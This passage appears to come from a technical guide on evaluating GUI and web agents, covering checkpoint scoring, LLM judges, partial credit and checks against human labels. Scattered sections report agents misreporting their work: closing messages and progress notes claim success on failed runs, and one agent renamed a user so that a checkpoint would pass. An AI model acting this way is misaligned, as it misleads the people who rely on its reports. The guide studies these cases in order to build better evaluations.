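- The behaviour checker is for things that neither commands nor records capture, such as asking a necessary question or passing a task to a specialist agent with the right information. Two LLM judges assess the run, and both have to approve it.

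This is sensible, because a check of the final state alone would miss an operation or a conversation that the task required.

A command check alone can be too generous. On the 89 tasks that called for a specialist agent, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both chose the right specialist 83.1% of the time, but they met all the requirements, including suitable follow-up, in only 59.6% and 51.7% of cases, respectively. A scorer that checked only the choice of specialist would have missed this difference of about 8 points.

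Zhu and colleagues could use state checks freely because they built the phone and its database. In a commercial application such as Ctrip, the important records are on the company's servers, and a flight search may leave no saved record. For such tasks, the best available evidence is usually what the application shows on the screen.

### What replaced key phrases after Mobile-Bench

Researchers at Xiaomi worked on two successors to Mobile-Bench, and each replaces the key-phrase check in a different way.

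In Mobile-Bench-v2, Xu and colleagues use slots, which are the specific details in a request. For a request to buy a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip, 16 GB of memory, 512 GB of storage and a Midnight finish, the slots are the model, the memory and storage, and the colour. Each slot is tied to the screen where the agent has to handle it, and the agent earns credit there.

Xu and colleagues start with a route through stored screens. They use language models to infer what each action achieved, extract the slots from the changes between screens, and insert them into a template to produce the request. Most test-writers instead start with the request and then guess which words will appear in the application. Because Xu and colleagues derive the request and the criteria for credit from the same screens, mismatches such as "flight" and "air ticket" should be less common.

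Checking changes between screens also helps when button labels are ambiguous. On one coffee-ordering screen, identical plus buttons add a hazelnut latte and a cookie mocha. A key-phrase check for the plus sign can't distinguish them, but the change on the next screen can. With this method, however, an agent can earn credit only on routes within the stored collection of screens.

MobileBench-OL runs on real devices and uses rules about screen elements. One task is to find the subway route from South Railway Station to Fengtai Station in Amap. The rule requires the following on a screen in the map application:

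- The "Public Transportation" tab is selected.
- The field for the starting point contains "South Railway Station".
- The field for the destination contains "Fengtai Station".

A set of key phrases could pass an agent that reversed the stations, but this rule would not. For a tap, a rule can require the agent to touch a point inside the correct button, as the avatar task does.

In the ticket task, a similar rule would check for Beijing in the departure field, Shanghai in the destination field and 12 December in the date field of the search the agent submitted. It would correctly score dates that the agent picked from a calendar or later overwrote. Because some of Ctrip's fields share an identifier, the rule would also need their labels or positions to tell them apart.

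These rules still contain text, but they tie it to a specific place on the screen. An update that changes a label or identifier can break the rules. Wu and colleagues also had to allow for actions that nobody can undo between tests. For a daily sign-in task, they accept either a tap on "Sign In" or a message saying that the user has already signed in today.

MobileBench-OL keeps the idea of checkpoint coverage, reporting the share of sub-conditions met alongside the success rate. The main change is in the evidence used for each checkpoint.

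### Inferring earlier steps from the final result

Some steps, such as reading a file, leave no lasting change, so a scorer usually has to look for them in the action history. It can then falsely reject a step because the agent used a different file path or opened the file another way.

Milsom deals with this by giving what the thesis calls "make-good" credit. The year-end tax task has four checkpoints, each worth one point:

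1. The action history shows that the agent opened the client's three files on income, gains and dividends.
2. The totals in the report match the totals recalculated from those files.
3. The report is in the right place.
4. The report has the right columns and number format.

Suppose an agent reads all three files in a way that the search doesn't recognize and then produces a perfect report. Counting each checkpoint separately gives 3/4. Under the make-good rule, the correct final report also earns credit for the first checkpoint, so the agent gets 4/4.

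This repair makes sense when the final result is almost impossible to produce without the earlier step. An agent is unlikely to guess three exact totals, for example. But another task in the benchmark asks whether a colleague's savings would cover six months of expenses, and the answer is either pass or fail. An agent that guessed would be right about half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it read the accounts.

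The rule also hides how an agent got its result, which is a problem when the process itself matters. If an agent got the right figures from an old copy, or from a file it wasn't supposed to open, it would still get credit for consulting the proper sources. A false acceptance in the final check also does more damage, because it can earn credit for two checkpoints. A test-writer can keep the benefit and avoid much of the harm by recording inferred credit separately from observed credit.

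Recalculating the answer also provides the price check that the revised test case 3 still lacks. If the scorer saves the list of direct flights that the agent saw, it can find the lowest price and compare it with the agent's answer. This works only if the agent displayed the full list, so the scorer needs to check that too.

### Handing the comparison to LLM judges

An LLM judge can accept wording that nobody thought to list. It can also assess things that the other checks can't, such as whether a recommendation answers the user's question.

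H Company replaced WebArena's string matching with five voting judges when it tested *Surfer 2*. It wanted to grade the 176 must-include tasks more strictly and the 45 exact-match tasks more leniently.

The agent scored 69.6% with this method after H Company corrected 71 faulty tasks by hand, including one that expected 24 orders when the right number was 21. Without the corrections, it scored 67.4%. Neither score uses the original string matching, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference the judges made.

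H Company puts the error rate of LLM-based evaluation at 5–10%. Voting can reduce this, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If five judges were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Five copies of the same model reading the same answer are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit is probably much smaller.

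Requiring unanimity, as MobilePA-Bench does, lets fewer failed runs pass but rejects more successful ones. Under this rule, two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would pass only 1% of failed runs but reject 19% of successful ones.

#### How WebJudge reads a run

A judge that sees only the last screen misses earlier steps, while one that sees every screen may have too much to process. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, propose a compromise called WebJudge:

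1. A model reads the request and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It decides whether the run succeeded, using the request, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

The key points are much like checkpoints, although WebJudge gives a single verdict and no partial credit.

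Xue and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of people for six agents on 300 web tasks. Agreement averaged 83.6% with GPT-4o as the judge and 85.7% with o4-mini. GPT-4o gave every agent a higher success rate than people did, by 7.8 points on average, while o4-mini gave every agent a lower one, by 3.8 points on average.

In the published figures for OpenAI's Operator agent, people judged 61.3% of its runs successful, while the GPT-4o judge passed 71.8%. The two disagreed on 18.2% of runs. Together with the 10.5-point gap, this means the judge wrongly passed about 14% of all runs and wrongly failed about 4%. With o4-mini as the judge, about 7% were wrongly passed and 10% wrongly failed. Changing the judge's model changed Operator's score by 13.5 points, even though the runs were the same.

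### Why judges give too much credit

Xue and colleagues found that the agent's closing message was a major cause of false passes in an older judging method. Agents often claimed to have met requirements they had not met, and the judge accepted these claims. WebJudge therefore leaves out the closing message. This is a good rule for judging actions, but when the task is to answer a question, the judge has to read the answer. It can then check the message against the screens instead of treating it as evidence.

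Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, describe the same weakness. An agent may identify the customer, explain its plan and end with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. They tried to make a judge less likely to pass such runs by developing its instructions from runs with known outcomes. On customer-service tasks, the share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%.

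The fall in false passes is encouraging but amounts to only three runs. The percentages are consistent with nine false passes out of 52 failures with general instructions and six with the new ones. The judge was also a small model with 7 billion parameters, so its error rate is weak evidence of how the strongest judges of late 2026 would perform.

Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass is worse than a false fail, because it can lead a developer to release a broken agent, while a false fail only requires another attempt. This is reasonable when the verdict is used to decide whether to release an agent. In a comparison of agents, false fails matter just as much, because they can affect one agent more than another.

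Whether a judge is better than string matching also depends on what the score is for. Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on the runs in AgentRewardBench, which experts had already judged. With GPT-4o, WebJudge's success rates differed from the experts' by an average of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the benchmarks' own rules. But 26% of the runs WebJudge passed were failures, compared with 16% of those the rules passed. Its success rates were closer partly because its false passes offset its false fails. Someone who wants an agent's overall success rate might therefore prefer WebJudge, while someone collecting successful runs to train another agent might prefer the rules.

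### The question put to the judge

Even with the same judge and the same runs, the wording of the instructions can change the result. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, compared agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on 300 web tasks. They asked each judge two questions:

- Did the task probably succeed?
- Does the record support the conclusion that it succeeded?

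With a judge called Astra that was given the last screenshot and the full list of actions, Claude's success rate was 26.7% on the first question and 14.5% on the second. Qwen's rates were 18.3% and 13.2%, so Claude's lead shrank from 8.3 percentage points to 1.3.

The lead shrank in all five combinations of judge and screenshots, by between 1.2 and 7.0 points, though in two of them the change could be due to chance. The effect is therefore real in some settings, but its size under one judge can't be assumed to hold for another.

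A third version of the question, which also let Astra answer that the record didn't settle the matter, helps explain the result. Astra gave that answer for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. The first version makes the judge guess about these runs, and the second counts them all as not successful. Both are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which was used.

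Better records can settle some of these cases. In one task, the agent had to choose the product in the second row and second column of a page. Claude clicked the correct product, but Qwen clicked the second product in the first row. Using the original record, Astra judged both successful on the first question and neither on the second. After Wang and colleagues added information linking each position to its product and page, Astra judged only Claude successful on each question.

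For checkpoints, this suggests asking the judge about one requirement at a time, such as whether the submitted search was for 12 December. The judge should cite the screen or action that supports its answer, or say that the record is unclear. Reporting unclear cases separately keeps gaps in the record from looking like agent failures.

### Matching the check to the requirement

Most tasks need more than one kind of check. The ticket task, for example, can use a package check for the application, a screen rule for the search and a recalculated price for the answer, without an LLM judge. Of the checks that fit a requirement, the one that takes the least compute is usually also the easiest to inspect when a score looks wrong.

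| What the run has to show | Suitable check | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used one of the acceptable applications | Package check | It says nothing about what the agent did there |
| The agent tapped a particular button | Label with known alternatives, plus the button's identifier or position | Updates can change all of these |
| A city, date or amount is in the right field | Normalized value in a named field on the screen | The value must still be there when the agent submits the form |
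| The agent searched for something that has many names | Synonym list or embedding similarity | Similar wording can hide a wrong value |
| The agent created, changed or deleted a record | State check before and after the run | The check should also reject unwanted changes |
| The agent used a required command | API check with normalized values | The command may not have achieved anything |
| The agent calculated a figure or produced a table | Recalculation from the source data | The source data must be complete |
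| The agent consulted a source | Search of the action history, or credit inferred from a result that is hard to guess | Inferred credit can hide a skipped step |
| The agent gave useful advice or asked a necessary question | LLM judge with a narrow question and the option of "unclear" | The judge may believe the agent's own claims |

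## Reading the coverage score and testing it against people

A coverage score is easier to interpret next to a pass rate for the same runs. Deng and colleagues published both in 2024 for agents running on four models. These models are now far behind the best, so the figures are mainly useful for practising how to read such scores. Level 1 counts only packages, while level 2 also counts key phrases and commands. All figures are percentages.

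| Model behind the agent | Simplest tasks: pass rate | Simplest: level 1 | Simplest: level 2 | Several applications: pass rate | Several: level 1 | Several: level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 44.6 | 46.1 | 34.9 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 21.4 |
| LLaMA-70B | 56.6 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 13.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.9 | 66.8 | 76.2 | 15.5 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 26.5 | 61.3 | 53.0 |

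On tasks with several applications, the GPT-4 agent passed only about a quarter, but it used 61% of the required applications and met 53% of all checks. It usually stalled partway, which Deng and colleagues attribute to agents exploring one application without being able to tell when to move on to the next. The agent's average of 44.9 steps, out of a maximum of 50, fits this explanation. The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish these partial attempts from ones where the agent never found the first application.

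The coverage scores on these tasks may be too low. Because the agents' memory was limited, Deng and colleagues kept only the 20 most recent entries in the action history. If the scorer used the same shortened list, it would have missed anything the agent did early in a long run, including its work in the first application. Deng and colleagues don't specify which list the scorer used.

### When the two scores disagree

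The pass rate can also be wrong, because GPT-4 judged whether each task was complete from the state of the phone after the run, including the runs of the agent that used GPT-4. When the pass rate and the coverage disagree, a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which one is wrong.

Coverage and pass rate disagree for LLaMA-13B on the simplest tasks, where its pass rate was 44.6% and its coverage was 34.9%. If every passed run had met all its checkpoints, average coverage would have been at least 44.6%. Even if the failed runs met no checkpoints, the passed runs met at most 34.9/44.6, or 78%, of theirs on average.

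Deng and colleagues attribute this to weaker models stopping early and wrongly treating the task as complete. For that to raise the pass rate, GPT-4 must also have judged unfinished runs complete. Some runs may instead have completed the task by a route that the checkpoints didn't allow for. Deng and colleagues give early stopping as the reason for GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 on tasks with one application and several things to do. GPT-3.5 had a higher pass rate there, 64% against 63%, but lower coverage, 71.3% against 77.4%. The lead in pass rate is three tasks out of 300, so it could be chance.

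Averages can hide larger disagreements. Deng and colleagues also break down the simplest tasks by type of application. This breakdown appears to be for the GPT-4 agent, since its averages are close to that agent's overall scores. On the 30 social tasks, the pass rate was 77% but only 57% of runs used the right application, so at least six runs passed without meeting the package check. At least eight runs did the same on the 46 home-life tasks. On the 18 travel tasks, the pass rate was only 39%, well below the scores of 83% at level 1 and 68% at level 2.

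A person would need to look at those 14 or more runs to find out what happened. If the agent did what the user wanted in a different application, the package check was too narrow. If the agent never opened a suitable application, GPT-4 was wrong to pass the run.

### How much of a fall is built in?

Coverage can also mislead when researchers compare two versions of an agent. The GPT-4 agent's coverage on multi-application tasks fell from 53.0% to 31.7% when it lost its commands, but as noted earlier, part of this drop resulted from how the comparison was designed.

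A rough calculation suggests that losing the API checks accounts for most of the 21.3-point drop. About 29.4% of all checks in the benchmark are API checks. If the same is true of these tasks, and if the original agent met API checks as often as other checks, they contributed 0.294 × 53.0 = 15.6 points to its score. Losing them would explain that much of the drop, and the remaining 5.7 points would reflect a real decline in the agent's other work.

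Both assumptions are uncertain. If 29.4% of the credit on the simplest tasks depended on commands, the agent without commands could have scored at most 70.6% on them, but it scored 72.7%. The share of credit that depends on commands must therefore differ between groups of tasks.

The fall in the agent's pass rate shows that it did get worse. It used an average of 49.2 of its 50 steps, which suggests that many runs ran out of steps. A fairer comparison of coverage would remove the API checks from both versions and score only what both could do.

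A second experiment shows why the two levels are useful. On 50 of the simplest tasks, Deng and colleagues removed the short progress summary that the agent writes after each step. The agent still found the right application, with level 1 staying at 82%, but did much worse inside it. Level 2 fell from 79.7% to 29.2% and the pass rate from 76% to 24%.

The matching figures for tasks with several things to do are unreliable because the columns seem to be in the wrong order. The unmodified agent is listed with 63% at level 1, 72.66% at level 2 and a pass rate of 77%, but the main results give 63% as its pass rate, 72.66% as its level 1 score and 77.35% as its level 2 score. Moving the headings fixes this row but gives the agent without summaries a pass rate of 63% and a level 1 score of 18%, which makes no sense. The paper also says the pass rate fell from 77% to 62% without an initial plan,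 but these figures are probably coverage scores.

### Combining partial and full credit

Even a correct coverage score doesn't assess the final result, as Deng and colleagues concede. Later benchmarks therefore give separate weight to finishing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, put both kinds of credit into one number. Their benchmark, TheAgentCompany, has 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, where an agent browses internal websites, writes code and sends messages to simulated colleagues. Each checkpoint is worth a number of points that depends on its importance, and the score for a task is:

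score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

One task is to wrap up a work cycle in a software project. The agent in the published example earned these points:

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next cycle | 2/2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1/1 |
| Download the code and run a test-coverage program | 1/2 |
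| Share a summary report | 0/2 |
| Revise the report after the manager's feedback | 0/1 |

The agent earned 4 of 8 points and didn't finish, so its score is 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. One with 7 points would score 0.44, and the eighth point would raise that to 1.

The bonus can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent completes one of two tasks and does nothing on the other, while a second agent earns 90% of the points on both. With the bonus, their averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the first agent ranks higher. That order is right if unfinished work is worth little to the user. A developer who wants to know how far the agents got would prefer the plain averages, which are 0.50 and 0.90.

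The formula also makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Reversing the formula gives the share of points earned, 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%, which can be compared with an ordinary coverage score.

A language model does some of the marking in 51 of the tasks. The scorer searches for keywords first and calls the model only if it doesn't find them, so the model can correct a false rejection by the keyword search but not a false acceptance. Xu and colleagues also give full credit when the final product is correct but an intermediate step was scored incorrectly, much like the "make-good" rule described earlier.

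An agent might pass a checkpoint without doing the work. In one of their runs, the agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask for help, so it renamed another user to match. A check that looked only for a message to someone with that name would have given credit.

### Progress against finished work in *OSWorld 2.0*

*OSWorld 2.0* reports the two kinds of credit as separate scores. The table shows some results from its June 2026 release. The last column is calculated from the other two as (partial − full) / (100 − full), since a completed task has a partial score of 100%.

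| Model behind the agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

(The last two agents could take only one action per turn, while the others could take several.)

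GPT-5.5 made slightly more progress than Opus 4.7 on average but completed fewer tasks. Opus 4.7 is therefore the better choice for handing over whole tasks, though someone who plans to finish the work by hand might be equally happy with either.

The last column also adds something to the comparison with later agents. The gap between the two scores was no smaller for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in late November, so it might seem that unfinished runs had not improved. But the average credit on unfinished tasks rose from 43% to 54% and 62%. The gap stayed about the same because there were fewer unfinished tasks, and the agents got further on each. (Because of Anthropic's changes to the test, the 62% for Fable 5.1 isn't fully comparable.)

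Completing a task is hard partly because each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, of tasks. Checkpoints aren't actually independent, because one early mistake often causes several failures and some tasks are much easier than others. But the calculation shows why an agent can have a high partial score and a low completion rate, especially on long tasks. None of the agents in the benchmark's comparison by task length completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

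Errors in the scoring add up in the same way. Language-model judges decide 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of any one task's score. They answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets a visual requirement. The researchers tested each question on correct results and similar-looking wrong ones, and used it only if the judges were consistently accurate. If judges still wrongly denied a tenth of the credit they control, a perfect agent would lose only about 1.2 points of its partial score. Its completion rate could fall much further, because one wrong "no" fails the whole task.

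### What happens between checkpoints

Zhang, Liang and colleagues object that checkpoints say nothing about how the agent got from one to the next. An agent that goes straight through a task and one that spends ten steps in a loop can meet the same checkpoints and get the same score. In Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, the remedy is GraceBench, a benchmark that maps the screens of ten phone applications and the actions that connect them. For each step of a run, an evaluator compares a video of the screen with the map and gives the step one of four labels:

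- **On path:** the step is a valid move towards the goal.
- **Stagnation:** nothing meaningful changes.
- **Deviation:** the agent leaves the part of the map that is relevant to the task.
- **Recovery:** the agent comes back to it.

Eleven models each attempted 169 tasks twice, once with only the goal and once with step-by-step instructions. Of the 3,718 runs, 1,294 succeeded, and 51% of these successes contained at least one deviation or loop. Among pairs of agents that succeeded on the same task with the same completion score, 23% differed by at least 20 percentage points in the share of their steps that were deviations.

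How much a detour matters depends on the task. If the user wants to set an alarm, an unnecessary tap wastes a second or two. If a company uses the agent to test its software and measure performance, a detour spoils the measurements. In applications where some actions can't be undone, a wrong action can do lasting damage. A run counts toward the 51% even if its only detour was harmless, so the figure doesn't mean that half the successes were unsatisfactory.

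The results also show a risk in treating one route as the standard. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 63.9% of tasks and made 73.9% of the required moves between screens. With only the goal, it completed the same share of tasks but made only 62.6% of the required moves. Its path score therefore fell by 11 points and ended up below its success rate, as LLaMA-13B's had in 2024. Here, at least, the likely reason is that a strong agent took different routes. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the goal without making every move on the reference path.

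GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest success rate and the lowest score for recovering from deviations. It isn't necessarily worse at correcting mistakes, because a strong agent makes fewer easy mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to recover from.

Checks of the final state can miss harm as well as detours. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but included a file with a secret access key. In another, an agent filled the disk by downloading audio files. The benchmark checks for such side effects separately. A Mobile-Bench user without a map of every application could at least report the number of steps, the number of failed actions and how often the agent repeated the same action on the same screen, all of which are already in the action history.

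### Following progress step by step

Calculating coverage after every step, not only at the end, shows where a run stalled. Gan and colleagues define progress after step t as

P(t) = (number of subgoals verified after step t) / (number of subgoals)

and the gain from a step as P(t) − P(t − 1). In the air-ticket run, the opening command meets two of the six checkpoints, and the entries for "air ticket", "Beijing" and "Shanghai" meet one each. Its curve over the eight steps is 33%, 50%, 50%, 67%, 67%, 83%, 83% and 83%. The flat end begins when the agent fails to enter the date.

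Gan and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, in the setting with 25 steps and a written guide. The first six actions brought average gains of 23.6, 19.0, 9.9, 8.6, 7.4 and 4.2 percentage points. More than half of that gain came from the first two steps, when the agent was finding the right page and gathering initial information. It spent more of its later steps checking, recovering from mistakes and searching again. Repeated scrolling up and down was the main cause of 32 of the 102 failures, which fits the shrinking gains.

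However, these gains come from the agent's own progress notes, which were available for only 91 of the 165 tasks. The notes were often too optimistic. In seven failed runs, the agent claimed to have completed 100% of the task. Reviewers checked progress in 40 failed runs that had used up all their steps, and none had reached 100% at any point. Their highest verified progress averaged 56%, and eight had reached at least 80%. The early rise is plausible, but a developer should base the curve on checks of the software and use the agent's notes only to find steps worth checking.

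Progress, P(t), can also go down. If an agent enters the right date and then overwrites it, P(t) falls when the scorer checks the form. It doesn't fall when the scorer searches the history, because the history still contains the earlier entry. Gan and colleagues therefore also record the highest progress reached so far. If the final value is much lower than the highest, the agent had the right result and lost it. A developer would fix this by teaching the agent to stop rather than by giving it more steps.

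### Testing a scorer against people

All these readings depend on the scorer detecting success when it occurs. People can test this by judging a sample of the same runs. The procedure is simplest for a scorer that accepts or rejects whole runs, but the same steps work for individual checkpoints.

#### Why accuracy isn't enough

Accuracy, the share of runs on which the scorer and people agree, is misleading when few runs succeed. The 95% accuracy reported for LlamaTouch had this problem. The table uses invented numbers for 500 runs, of which 25 (5%) actually succeeded.

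| Invented scorer | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that succeeded | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Strict wording | 10 | 9 | 96.6% | 90% | 36% | 2.0% |
| Loose wording | 38 | 23 | 96.6% | 61% | 92% | 7.6% |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the scorer accepted. The strict and loose scorers each make 17 mistakes, so they are equally accurate. But the strict scorer misses 16 of the 25 successes, while the loose one accepts 15 failures. The strict scorer's estimate of the success rate is therefore less than half the true rate, and the loose scorer's is about one and a half times the true rate. A scorer that rejected every run would be only 1.6 points less accurate than either.

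The two scorers would also no longer tie with a better agent. If half of the 500 runs succeeded and the scorers kept the same error rates, the strict scorer would be right on 68% of runs and the loose one on 94%. Accuracy measured on weak agents is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on strong ones.

#### Choosing and labelling the runs

A sample should include both accepted and rejected runs, because reviewing only rejected runs, as Gan and colleagues did, can't reveal false acceptances. Reviewers should also check each agent separately, because AgentRewardBench showed that the same rules can understate one agent's success far more than another's.

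Two people then label each run without seeing the scorer's result or each other's labels. They need a written rule for what counts as success and which evidence to trust. Gan and colleagues rank the state of the website first, followed by screenshots, the result of each action, the final answer and the agent's own notes. Their reviewers never accepted a claim in the notes that conflicted with the website.

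Agreement between the two people has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose each of them labels 95% of runs as failures. By chance alone they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers actually agree on 93% of runs, kappa is 0.025/0.095, or 0.26, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A value this low usually means that the rule for success is unclear, and the reviewers should clarify it before anyone concludes that the scorer is wrong.

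#### Correcting the headline rate

The labels make it possible to correct the reported success rate:

corrected rate = a × p + (1 − a) × m

Here a is the share of runs that the scorer accepted, p is its precision, and m is the share of rejected runs that succeeded. In another invented example, the scorer accepts 100 of 500 runs. Reviewers check 50 accepted and 50 rejected runs, and find that 45 of the accepted runs and 5 of the rejected runs succeeded. The corrected success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, or about 26% instead of the reported 20%. That is about 130 successes, of which the scorer accepted about 90, so its recall was about 69%.

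With such a small sample, the corrected rate could be off by about 7 points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected runs, because there are four times as many of them. Labelling 20 accepted and 80 rejected runs would take the same effort and reduce the margin to about 6 points. Even if a sample of 50 rejected runs contains no successes, up to about 6% of all rejected runs could still be successes.

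For a coverage score with equally weighted checks, the reviewers label individual checkpoints instead of runs. The formula stays the same, with *a* as the share of checkpoints credited. They should calculate separate error rates for packages, phrases and commands to see which kind of check needs repair. They should also label whether each run gave the user the right result. If runs with 90% coverage succeed no more often than runs with 60%, the checkpoints aren't measuring useful progress.

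#### Does the ranking hold?

Even an imperfect scorer may put agents in the right order. To test this, the evaluator can rescore the saved runs, without running any agent again:

1. Change the weights, for example from equal weight per item to equal weight per kind of check.
2. Add synonyms that appeared in correct runs, and remove alternatives that accepted wrong ones.
3. Leave out each kind of check in turn.
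4. Compare the ranking with the original one and with the ranking from the human labels.

In the June results from *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 0.6 points on the partial score but trailed by 5.2 points on completed tasks, so their ranking depends on how the two scores are weighted. In a weighted average of the two, GPT-5.5 leads only if completion has a weight below about 10%. With equal weights, as in TheAgentCompany's formula, Opus 4.7 leads 33.6 to 31.3.

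The choice of tasks can affect rankings as much as the choice of weights. Zhang and colleagues split their tasks into random halves 1,000 times, ranked the eleven models on each half and compared the two rankings. For deviations with step-by-step instructions, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.95, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the number of steps an agent needed to recover, the average was only 0.58, so the recovery ranking depends much more on which tasks are in the test.

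When comparing only two or three agents, an evaluator can draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set. The evaluator then recalculates the scores from each agent's saved runs on those tasks and repeats this process a few thousand times, drawing a new sample each time. If the leading agent comes first in 99% of the samples, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few lucky tasks. If it comes first in only 60%, the evaluator should report a tie.
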